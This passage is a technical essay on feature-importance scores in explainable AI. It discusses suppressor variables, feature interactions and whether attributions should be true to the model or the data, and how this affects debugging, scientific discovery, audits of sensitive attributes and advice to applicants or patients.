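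x₂ carries no information about the target on its own, but it does when combined with x₁. If we already know that x₁ is 6, learning that x₂ is 5 lets us infer that the signal is 1. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but define importance by each feature's own relation to the target.

That definition fails when features interact. In the example from Gjølbye and colleagues, the target depends on whether two signals have the same sign, so knowing only x₁ or only x₂ doesn't help predict it. By the one-feature definition, none of the three features could be important, although together they determine the answer. Gjølbye and colleagues sensibly still count x₁ and x₂ as informative, but this requires a definition for groups of features. Wilming and colleagues list interactions among the cases that still need a definition.

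Both sides accept the value of −5, so the more useful question is what someone wants to use it for. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that applicants who want to know why a model made its decision need scores that reflect the model, while scientists looking for real relationships need scores that reflect the data.

### Debugging, discovery and advice

Someone debugging the electrode model needs the −5. If the second electrode comes loose and reads zero, the output jumps to 6, and the pattern (1, 0) doesn't show this. But the score can't identify a shortcut by itself, because a feature that misleads the model on new data can get the same score as one that usefully cancels noise. To tell them apart, the debugger also has to check how the feature relates to the target, both in the training data and where people will use the model.

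This matters for sensitive attributes such as sex. Wilming and colleagues describe a disease that is equally common in both sexes, with a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a nonzero score. A clinician might wrongly conclude from this score that sex affects the risk of the disease. An auditor could correctly conclude that the model uses sex, but would need more than the score to decide whether that use is unfair.

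The argument from the data is much stronger in scientific discovery, because a researcher who relied on the −5 would look for the signal at the wrong electrode. The networks that Rahman and colleagues trained on children's brain scans also receive the scanner's serial number and measures of head motion. These inputs could get high scores just because they help the networks correct the scans. Patterns have limits here too, because, as Haufe and colleagues note, they also highlight channels that reflect other brain processes if those are correlated with the one under study.

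Advice on which feature to change depends on whether the aim is a different model output or a different real-world outcome. An applicant who wants a different decision from a model can change a suppressor, because that changes the output. The same advice may not help a patient who wants to get well. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that changing a suppressor may have no effect on the target in the real world. Changing an informative feature may have no effect either. For example, a thermometer reading is informative about a fever, but cooling the thermometer doesn't cure the fever. Finding out what would help the patient takes evidence about causes, such as a trial that changes the feature and measures the outcome.
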